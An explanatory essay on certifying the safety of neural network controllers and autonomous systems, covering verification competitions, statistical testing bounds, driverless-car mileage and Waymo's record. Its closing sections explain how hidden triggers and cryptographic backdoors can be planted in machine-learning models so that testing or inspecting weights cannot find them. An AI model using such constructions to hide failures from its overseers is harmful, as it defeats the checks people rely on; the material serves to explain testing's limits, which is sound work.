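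The number of parts can still become very large when there are many variables. Halving each of 12 variables three times gives 2³⁶ boxes, or about 69 billion, and a GPU can handle tens of thousands at once. The method is practical only if most boxes pass while they are still large. For networks that take images as input, with thousands of variables, verifiers generally split on the ReLUs instead, treating positive and negative inputs to a ReLU as separate cases. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to how it includes the assumed signs in the linear bounds.

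### The 2026 competition

Verification tools have competed every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest round, in which 13 tools took part. Each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool had to prove that the property holds for all inputs in a given region or produce an input that violates it. The main track had 3,373 tasks in 24 benchmarks, and the time limit averaged a little over two minutes per task. The organisers ran all the tools on rented computers of equal cost.

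A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, so it needed 15 correct answers to make up for one mistake. It lost no points for giving up. The organisers then scaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100, which gave every benchmark the same weight.

α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 tasks, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a violation in the other 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 92%, and PyRAT third with 79%. Two researchers had produced Vibecheck in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple used a search for counterexamples and linear bounds, but no branch-and-bound. It solved 46% of the tasks and proved only 544 properties, which gives a rough idea of how much the splitting contributes.

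The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, but size was a poor predictor of difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 tasks on the largest network, the image classifier VGGNet-16, but only 123 of 200 on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The VGGNet-16 tasks concerned small changes to particular images, in some cases to a single pixel. A safety certificate usually involves a much smaller network, but it makes a much broader claim because it has to hold over a whole region of states.

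Four of the main-track benchmarks came from control:

| Benchmark | What the tools had to check | Inputs | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advice from an aircraft collision-avoidance system | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| LinearizeNN | Whether an aircraft taxiing controller stays close to a linear formula | 4 | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| cersyve | Neural safety certificates for common control tasks | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
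| LSNC-ReLU | Lyapunov stability of a simulated quadrotor | 6 | 275 | 80 of 80 |

Some of the ACAS Xu tasks originally ran for days without finishing, but three tools have now solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per task. These tasks check only the network's advice, not where the aircraft then flies. The cersyve and LSNC-ReLU tasks also include the system's dynamics. LSNC-ReLU was the hardest of the four sets of tasks for most tools, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties.

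### Wrong answers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in the main track. Agate gave 955 wrong answers, mostly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one, while Vibecheck and PyRAT gave none.

These counts include only detectable mistakes. In most tasks nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, for example, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 tasks, while no other tool managed more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT may be better at transformers than the other tools, or some of its proofs may be false, since it gave ten wrong answers on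 other benchmarks.

SoundnessBench is a benchmark designed to catch false proofs. Some of its tasks contain counterexamples deliberately hidden from the usual search. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 tasks and got the last one wrong, which was its only mistake in the competition. Vibecheck solved 53 but came first on this benchmark because it made no mistakes.

Rounding causes a subtler disagreement. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a computer running the network rounds the result of every operation. In earlier years the organisers allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be marked correct. Under the stricter 2026 rules, a tool still gets full points for a counterexample that misses a true violation by no more than 0.0001, but that counterexample no longer counts as evidence against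 another tool's proof.

Rounding error seems to have mattered in a benchmark on adaptive cruise control, in the competition's smaller second track. α,β-CROWN reported that the property held in 34 of the 50 tasks and failed in 16, but Vibecheck reported violations in 17. The two tools must have disagreed on at least one task, yet neither lost points. Probably a counterexample was so close to the limit that whether it counted as a violation depended on rounding. A certifier can avoid such cases by proving a slightly stronger property than necessary, with a margin larger than any rounding error.

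As a longer-term remedy, Ladner and colleagues suggest requiring each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. The certifier would then have to trust only that program, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

### The largest closed loops

Most VNN-COMP tasks involve one pass through a network. Proving that a closed loop is safe over many steps is harder, because the excess in each over-approximation carries into the next. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, notes that early tools for such systems often had large errors of this kind. According to *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), current tools still trade precision against scalability. FABRIC computes reachable sets both forwards and backwards in time to ease this trade-off.

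A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, covers closed loops with neural policies. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a new tool, CLIPPER, on the 12 tasks from the competition's 2025 round, in which a system must reach a goal and avoid unsafe states on the way. The largest systems include an airplane with 12 state variables and an attitude-control problem with six. CLIPPER solved both. An existing tool, immrax, also solved both but took four to six times as long, and another, CORA, gave inconclusive results. However, CORA was faster than CLIPPER on some of the smaller systems.

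A system with twelve variables is far too large for a grid, but it is still small by the standards of robotics. The networks are small too. The complete loops in cersyve, with dynamics, policy and certificate combined, have at most about 4,000 parameters and six state variables. The policy of Lin and colleagues' rover has about 17,000 parameters, and VGGNet-16 has roughly 8,000 times as many. If a policy steers from camera images, the plant model must also predict what the camera will see. LinearizeNN replaces the camera and the runway with a second neural network that generates images, so the result applies to the images that this network can produce.

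### The gap between model and system

All these methods need equations for the plant, and the equations may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made this objection to software proofs in general, because a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not to the real product in the real world. They considered this problem more fundamental than mistakes in the proofs themselves, which they expected better techniques to reduce greatly. α,β-CROWN's record of one detected mistake in more than 3,000 answers suggests that they were right about the mistakes.

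Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that other engineers deal with imperfect models by adding a margin. A bridge designer unsure of the load, for example, designs for a heavier one. They doubted that this would work for software, because it is often unclear what a heavier load would be. Describing the environment is still difficult more than thirty years later. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists correct and useful abstractions of the environment among the current challenges in verifying policies learned by trial and error.

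Control engineers reply that a plant does allow such a margin. They add a disturbance w to the model, assume only that it stays within some limit W, and prove safety for every disturbance within that limit. The disturbance represents wind, sensor noise, and any error in the equations. For the test system, the next state becomes 0.5x + w, which stays in [−1, 1] from every allowed start if W is at most 0.5. The engineer's equations can therefore be wrong by up to 0.5 at every step without invalidating the proof. α,β-CROWN can check such a claim by treating w as another input with its own range.

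The guarantee now depends on W, and the evidence for W has to come from measurements. In conformance testing, the certifier runs the real system, compares each recorded state with the model's prediction, and makes W large enough to cover the differences. This provides more information than counting failures, because a run of 1,000 steps gives 1,000 measurements of the model's error but only one pass-or-fail result. If the errors are all far below the limit and change smoothly from state to state, the certifier has some reason to expect that they will stay below it.

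Lin and colleagues used test data in this way for a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula steers according to these estimates. The researchers measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator, then proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 seconds from its starting state as long as the errors remained within limits that covered 99.68% of those measured. With limits that covered 99.7%, the same controller was no longer safe, though others with different settings were.

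The 99.68% coverage is per image, and a run contains many images. If the camera took ten images a second and the errors were independent, a 20-second run would have 200 images and only a 53% chance that all the errors stayed within the limits. The proof doesn't cover a run with an error outside them, though such a run need not end in an accident, because the proof assumes the worst errors the limits allow throughout the run. The images also came from a simulator, so the measurements don't show how large the errors would be with a real camera on a wet runway.

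Littlewood and Strigini describe a way to include this uncertainty in the result, which they call assumption coverage. The certifier estimates the probability that the assumption holds and, to be cautious, counts every violation of it as a failure. If the proof rules out failure whenever the disturbance stays within W, then

P_fail ≤ the probability that the disturbance exceeds W at some step of a run.

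With the proof, we study how often the model's error exceeds a limit instead of how often the system fails. This is often easier, but rare large errors are as hard to find by testing as rare failures.

In the defective test system, the two are the same event. If the fault is in the plant, the model's prediction from x = 0.9 is wrong by 1.55, about three times the proof's limit of 0.5. But 1,000 random runs would almost certainly all miss the defect. The tester would then record an error of exactly zero on every run, and the model would appear to be well within the limit.

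## What tests without a failure establish

A thousand random runs would almost certainly miss the defect in the test system, but they would still give some evidence about how often the system fails. Calculating the strength of that evidence requires no equations for the plant or the policy, because each run counts only as a pass or a failure. The same method therefore works for a thermostat and a driverless car.

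### The zero-failure bound

If a system fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that N runs all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. A tester who wants to certify that the failure probability is below p, with confidence 1 − δ, makes N large enough that a system exactly at the limit would rarely get through:

(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)). When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so

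N ≈ ln(1/δ)/p.

To show with 95% confidence that a system's probability of failure per run is below p, a tester needs about 3/p runs without a failure. For 99% confidence, the tester needs about 4.6/p. The 3 and 4.6 are approximate values of ln 20 and ln 100. A system with failure probability p would fail three times on average in 3/p runs, and the chance of seeing no failures when three are expected is about 5%.

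After N runs without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/N. Lowering that limit tenfold takes ten times as many runs, but raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 50% more.

To certify that the test system fails less than once in a million runs, a tester needs about 3 million runs without a failure for 95% confidence and 4.6 million for 99%. The defective version, which fails at a rate of exactly one in a million, would pass the shorter test about 5% of the time. The sound version would always pass but would get the same certificate, because no finite number of passes can establish a failure rate of zero. A computer can simulate 3 million runs of this system almost instantly, but a robot arm that takes a minute per run would need 5.7 years.

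### What the bound assumes

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the tester draws them from the operational distribution. The tester can mostly make the runs independent by resetting the system and drawing a new start and new disturbances for each one. Without a reset, the number of independent trials may be much smaller than it looks. For example, the test system can fail only on its first step, so a recording of 3 million steps from a single start is one trial.

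Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, describes how hard it can be to establish independence for real software. A company wants to run a safety function on an existing operating system and has logs of 100 million hours without a failure. Those hours are not separate trials, because an operating system carries information over from one moment to the next. The logs therefore don't establish a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, though they seem more than long enough to. A period from start-up to shutdown might count as one trial, but then everything that happened in it is a single input, and that exact sequence will probably never occur again. One period can also affect the next, since the Linux kernel uses leftover contents of memory to start its random-number generator.

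No one can fully check before deployment that the tests match the operational distribution, because that depends on future use. Suppose a tester certifies that the defective test system fails at most once in 100,000 runs, using starts drawn uniformly from [−1, 1]. This requires 300,000 runs without a failure, which the system completes with probability 74%, and the certificate is true for starts drawn this way. But if the starts in daily use lie between 0.89 and 0.91, as in the earlier example, the failure probability is ten times the certified limit.

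Ladkin gives a case where test and use differ in only one combination of inputs. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The developer's operating records will usually contain no periods in this mode. If a customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there despite an excellent record. In another case, a developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

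The tester also has to notice every failure. A missed failure counts as a pass, which makes the upper bound on the failure rate too low.

### When some runs fail

A failure during the test doesn't rule out a certificate, but it raises the bound. In 1934 Clopper and Pearson published the standard method for this case. After k failures in N runs, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ, with i running from 0 to k.

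Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N runs fail, so the left side is the probability that a system with failure probability p fails at most k times. For any p larger than the solution, that probability is below δ. With k = 0 the equation reduces to (1 − p)ᴺ = δ, the zero-failure bound.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many runs a tester needs to certify a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence. The table compares these numbers with those for a limit of one failure in a million runs with 95% confidence.

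| Failures in the test | Runs for a limit of 5%, 90% confidence | Runs for a limit of one in a million, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 77 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 105 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 132 | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 306 | 17.0 million |

A longer test that allows some failures is less likely to reject a good system. If the limit is one failure per million runs, a system that fails half that often has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million runs without a failure. It has a 77% chance of passing a test of 17 million runs that allows ten failures.

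A simpler method in many textbooks adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed failure rate. It is unreliable when failures are rare. If no run fails, the observed rate and its standard error are both zero, so the method gives an upper bound of zero even after a single run. GS and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson bound because it has at least the stated confidence for every sample size and every failure probability.

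### Stopping when the results look good

Each row of the table is valid only if the tester chose the number of runs in advance. A tester violates this condition by making 45 runs, certifying the system if none fails, and otherwise continuing to 77 runs with one failure allowed, then to 105 with two, and finally to 132 with three.

A system that fails in exactly 5% of runs has a 9.9% chance of getting a certificate after 45 runs. Later chances to pass add 4.6 percentage points at 77 runs, 3.1 at 105 and 2.3 at 132, so the total chance of a false certificate is about 20%, twice what the tester claims. With no limit on the number of runs, the system would eventually get a certificate, because its failure count would at some point be low enough by chance. Discarding a bad series and starting again has a similar effect, since ten attempts at the 45-run test give this system a 65% chance of passing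 at least once.

GS and colleagues suggest saving runs by continuing only while certification still looks feasible. Giving up early can't produce a false certificate. But a tester who also issues the certificate as soon as the bound drops below the limit is using the invalid procedure above. One remedy is to plan the checks in advance and divide δ among them. With four checks given equal shares, each would use 97.5% confidence to give 90% overall.

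### A test of twelve learned policies

GS and colleagues applied the Clopper-Pearson bound to policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. They used four training methods on a simulated walking robot, a simulated car and a simulated point-shaped robot. The tester could only send observations to a policy and receive actions. A run failed if the policy didn't complete its task or exceeded a budget for unsafe behaviour. The limit on the failure rate was 5% with 90% confidence, and they ran each policy 10,000 times in each set of conditions.

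Without added noise, only two of the 12 policies passed, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, a method that penalises unsafe behaviour. The walking robot failed in 0.81% of runs (upper bound 1.04%) and the point robot in 2.87% (upper bound 3.28%). The walking robot trained with ordinary TRPO completed its task in more than 98% of runs but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%.

The car trained with TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 4.60% of runs, but its bound was 5.10%, slightly too high to pass. The researchers tested each policy under nine levels of noise and divided δ by nine, so that all nine bounds would hold together with 90% confidence. If they had planned only the noise-free test, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the car would have passed.

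Adding random noise to the point robot's observations, scaled to 5% of each variable's range, raised its failure rate from 2.87% to 38.9%. Noise of 10% in its actions had almost no effect. The certificate for the noise-free simulator would therefore be badly wrong for a robot with poor sensors.

Ten thousand runs are plenty for a limit of 5%, but they can't support much stronger claims. Even if all of them had passed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been 0.03%, or about one failure in 3,300 runs.

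### Targets in aviation and industry

For a system that operates continuously, engineers usually state the limit as a number of failures per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in t hours is exp(−λt), so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ takes about 3/λ hours of testing without a failure.

The international standard IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels (SILs) for functions that protect people from dangerous equipment. Ladkin lists the failure-free record that each level would require. He notes that the standard sets these numbers for whole safety functions and sets no explicit numerical requirement for software. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil aviation.

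| Target | Limit | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1, continuous | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 460,000 hours |
| SIL 2, continuous | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million hours (340 years) | 4.6 million hours |
| SIL 3, continuous | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours |
| SIL 4, continuous | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours (34,000 years) | 460 million hours |
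| Civil aircraft | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours |
| SIL 4, on demand | 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |

The last row is for systems that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system. Testers can establish even the strictest level for these systems, because they can simulate the 30,000 emergencies required. Some projects have set much stricter targets. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) mentions a proposed British reactor whose protection system was to fail at most once in a billion demands. Establishing that would take 3 billion tests without a failure.

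The aviation limit looks extreme only when applied to a single aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour flight, or one failure in 10¹⁰ hours on average. Testing a single copy until it failed would take an expected 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years. They noted that such systems were rarely cheap enough to test more than ten copies. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more often than this would take even longer, 3 × 10¹⁰ hours without a failure.

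A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 10,000 computers can cover 3 × 10¹⁰ hours in about four months. Steering the simulation towards failures can reduce the work further. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They argued that the main doubts then concern the simulated environment and the program that judges whether each run was correct. The probability of an error in either can easily exceed one in a billion.

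The guidance for aircraft software current in 1993 gave no numerical failure limits, reasoning that no available method could show with enough confidence that software met them. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting evidence that could not show it. Others have since used similar calculations to defend the guidance, arguing that nobody should demand a number that can't be demonstrated. Littlewood and Strigini reply that if the evidence supports only limited confidence, the people deciding whether to accept the risk need to know that.

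### Testing while fixing bugs

Developers normally fix the fault behind each failure and continue testing. After a fix, the earlier test results no longer describe the current program, and the fix may have introduced a new fault. A tester can restart the count of failure-free tests from zero or use a reliability growth model, which predicts the current failure rate from how quickly earlier fixes improved the program.

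Butler and Finelli checked whether such models could make the aviation target achievable. Removing bugs from one experimental program, A1, had reduced its failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.00077. They fitted a curve in which each successive bug appears about a quarter as often as the one before. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in ten hours, so the target allows a failure probability of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

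According to the curve, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs. The 23rd would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, and finding it would take an expected 340,000 years. That is less than a third of the time plain testing would take, but it is still impractical. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures also hold only if the curve, which was fitted to a handful of fairly common bugs, is still accurate for extremely rare ones.

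Littlewood and Strigini explain that bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so developers remove them first. The remaining bugs take longer to find, and removing each one improves the program less. After 40 failures in tests of a military-style command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

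### Even odds of lasting as long again

A 95% confidence bound does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of meeting the limit. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to calculate that probability. This requires a prior, which describes how plausible the tester considered each failure rate before the test.

Their simplest prior treats all failure rates λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the tester weights each rate by the chance that it would produce such a record, exp(−λt₀). Scaling the weights so that they add up to 1 gives the density t₀ exp(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours is the average of exp(−λt) over this density:

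∫ exp(−λt) · t₀ exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t), with λ running from 0 to infinity.

A tester who has watched a system run for some time without a failure should give even odds that it will run for that long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that the system lasts another 1,000 hours is 50%, and the chance that it lasts another 9,000 is 10%. To give even odds that the system will last another billion hours, the tester would first have to observe a billion hours without a failure.

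This prior also gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, which matches the confidence bound. But that result depends on the prior, which Littlewood and Strigini admit is rather unrealistic. For the test system, the equivalent calculation gives about even odds that 1,000 passes will be followed by another 1,000. The true chance is 99.9% for the defective version and 100% for the sound one. Someone with good earlier evidence about the system could start from a more favourable prior, but the 1,000 passes would not justify it.

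### How many miles for a driverless car

Human drivers are the natural standard of comparison for driverless cars. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe.

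| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Actual rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

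The top row is the zero-failure bound: 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover this distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the safety of their cars by test-driving them before public release.

The bottom row is so demanding because a 20% improvement is easily confused with chance. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the true rate of the driverless cars, the required distance is

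n = λ₁ · ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁))².

The value 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level, and 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of success. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the distance. For a 5% improvement, the distance is 215 billion miles.

The formula uses the normal distribution, which is a good approximation when the test produces many events. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that mileage calculations of this kind are inaccurate for low crash numbers. This matters little for a 20% improvement, since the cars would have about 100 deaths in 11 billion miles, but it matters more for a large improvement. If driverless cars had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula would give only 177 million miles, yet even a record without any deaths needs 275 million miles for 95% confidence. The exact calculation gives about 580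 million miles, with up to two deaths allowed.

### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) put the total at about 220 million at the end of March, so the fleet now covers more than twice as far in a quarter as Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would in a year. Most of Waymo's miles come from a commercial service, so the public was already exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulated. Waymo uses a separate safety assessment to decide whether a new version is ready for the road, then checks that process against the crash record.

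The company compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The evidence is strong for injury crashes. Waymo's cars had about 180, while human drivers would have had about 1,020, a difference far too large to be chance. The human figure includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's count would still be about 74% lower.

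Far fewer crashes cause serious injury or death. Waymo had about three, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. For three observed crashes, the Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper bound of 7.75. If the human figure is exact, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is at most about 13% of the human rate.

Waymo publishes no separate result for fatal crashes because it has so far driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. A single death in a Waymo crash would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The 275 million figure also comes from a national death rate that includes motorways and motorcycles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Deaths are not independent either,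 since one crash can kill several people.

Waymo's record combines miles from many versions of the software because each version alone has too few. The combined rate shows how the service has performed so far, but a new version could have a fault that none of the earlier ones had. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and the cities get little or no snow. Quartz (2026) reports a similar caution from analysts, who point out that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance.

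An average over several cities can also hide differences between them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that in Austin, one of the four cities studied, Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers'. Waymo's own figures through June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both results can be right because they cover different periods and different kinds of crash.

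## Why testing alone cannot rule out a hidden failure

Enough passed tests can make the upper bound on the failure probability arbitrarily low, but never zero. This limit applies to every method of choosing tests and analysing the results, since for each method there is a defective system that will probably pass.

### Two systems with the same results

Suppose a tester receives either the sound or the defective test system, without knowing which, and makes 100,000 runs from random starts. Each start has a one-in-a-million chance of lying in the defect, so the chance that at least one of them does is

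1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

In the other 90.5% of cases, the defective system produces exactly the results the sound one would have produced from the same starts. The tester's verdict can depend only on the results and the tester's own choices, so it is also the same. A better statistical method would not help, because the data are identical for both systems.

The chances of certifying the two systems can therefore differ by at most 9.5 percentage points. A tester who always certifies the sound system will also certify the defective one at least 90.5% of the time. A tester who rejects the defective system 95% of the time will also reject the sound one at least 85.5% of the time.

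The zero-failure bound is still correct. After 100,000 passes, the tester can claim a failure probability below 0.003%, which is true of both systems. A longer test doesn't remove the problem, since even 3 million runs would have a 99.7% chance of missing a defect a thousand times narrower.

### Choosing the tests cleverly

Random starts are a crude way to look for a defect. A tester could instead use earlier results to choose each new start, which works well when warning signs precede failures. For example, if a car stops closer to an obstacle at each higher speed, the tester knows to try an even higher one.

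Suppose there is no warning, and the defect is in one randomly chosen cell of the interval [−1, 1], which is divided into a million cells of width 0.000002. In each query, the tester chooses a state and observes the next one. A run of ten steps counts as ten queries because it shows what the rule does at ten states. Until a query lands in the defect, every answer is half the chosen state, which the tester could have predicted. The answers therefore can't help the tester decide where to look next, so any strategy is equivalent to a list of states written in advance.

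A list of m states covers at most m of the million cells. If ε is the probability that a given cell contains the defect, here 0.000001, the chance of finding it is at most mε. With 100,000 queries that is 10%, compared with 9.5% for random starts, which sometimes land in the same cell twice. A randomized strategy chooses among such lists at random, so it has the same limit.

The 10% is an average over all locations of the defect, so every strategy has at least one location where its chance of finding the defect is 10% or less. Computer scientists call this step from the average to the worst case Yao's principle.

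Srivastava proves the same limit for systems with any kind of input, using unsafe inputs scattered over the whole input space. A polynomial with m random coefficients gives each input x a number h(x) between 0 and 1, and the system is unsafe wherever h(x) is below ε. The polynomial is calculated in modular arithmetic so that its values spread evenly. Just as knowing one point on a random straight line doesn't help predict its height elsewhere, a tester who has seen m − 1 values of the polynomial learns nothing about the next. Each new query therefore hits an unsafe input with probability ε, however the tester chooses it.

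### How large the error can be

Srivastava also calculates how wrong an estimate of the risk must be. The comparison is again between a safe model and an unsafe one that differs from it only on trigger inputs. The symbols are:

- ε, the probability that a test input is a trigger.
- δ, the probability that an input in use is a trigger. (This δ is unrelated to the one in a confidence level of 1 − δ.)
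- L, the difference between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs. Losses run from 0 to 1, so L is 1 if the unsafe model fails on every trigger and never otherwise.
- m, the number of tests.

The risk is the average loss in use, and for the unsafe model it is higher by δL. If a passive tester draws m independent test inputs at random, then for any method of estimating the risk, the expected error on at least one of the two models is at least

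(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The proof extends the two-system argument. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, no test input is a trigger and both models produce the same results. The tester must then give the same estimate for both. Since their risks differ by at least δL, this estimate is off by at least δL/2 for one of them, so the average error over the two models is at least δL/4.

If ε = 0.000001, δ = 0.1, L = 1 and m = 100,000, the bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. The unsafe model fails in 10% of its uses and the safe one never fails, and the tester's expected error on one of them must be at least about 2.3 percentage points. The true minimum is higher. When the two models give the same test results, the errors on them add up to at least δL, so their average is at least δL/2, which doubles the bound to 0.045.

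The table shows how Srivastava's bound changes with the number of tests, and what happens if triggers are no more common in use than in testing.

| Tests | Chance that all miss the trigger | Minimum error if δ = 0.1 | Minimum error if δ = ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.025 | 0.00000025 |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 0.023 | 0.00000023 |
| 1 million | 36.8% | 0.0092 | 0.000000092 |
| 3 million | 5.0% | 0.0012 | 0.000000012 |

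The alarming numbers come entirely from the gap between ε and δ. In the example, triggers are 100,000 times as common in use as in testing. Such a gap can arise unintentionally. Srivastava mentions a language model tested on text that contains hardly any abusive language, while some of its users write almost nothing but abusive language.

A tester who knew the operational distribution and drew the tests from it would easily find the same defect. A system that fails in 10% of its uses has only a 4% chance of passing 30 such tests. When δ equals ε, the tester may still miss the defect, but this matters much less because the defect causes only one failure in a million uses.

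The bound for adaptive testers, who choose each input after seeing earlier results, is

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers, this is only 0.000000225. It contains ε instead of δ because Srivastava places the triggers at random. On average, they make up a share ε of any distribution fixed beforehand, including the operational one. Clever testing can't reliably find such triggers, but ordinary users rarely meet them either. A large error can remain despite clever testing only if something leads users to the triggers that the tester can't find.

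### Triggers that nobody can find

Someone can deliberately hide a trigger that testing is very unlikely to find. Srivastava's construction uses a one-way function F, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret called a trapdoor. Each input is a pair of n-bit numbers (a, b), and the model is unsafe when F(b) = a. A tester who tries random pairs finds a trigger with probability 2⁻ⁿ per attempt, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for 128 bits. In use, whoever holds the trapdoor calculates a matching b for every a, so every input the model receives is a trigger and δ = 1. A tester with realistic computing power can do only negligibly better than guessing at telling this model from a safe one.

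The result holds only if the tester cannot compute F. Otherwise the tester could pick any b, calculate F(b) and query the pair. A secret 128-bit password would hide the failure just as well from someone who can only run the model.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a stronger construction, based on digital signatures. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a program that approves loans. The company can later tell a customer how to change a few unimportant digits of an application so that the program approves it. Even if the bank could query the company's program and an honest version side by side, finding a single application on which they differ would be computationally infeasible. Seeing some altered applications wouldn't let the bank make new ones.

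For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that reading all the weights and the training data doesn't help either. The dishonest company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. Detecting this would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. Access to the weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a hidden failure will be found, although it makes many failures easier to find.

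### What a look inside adds

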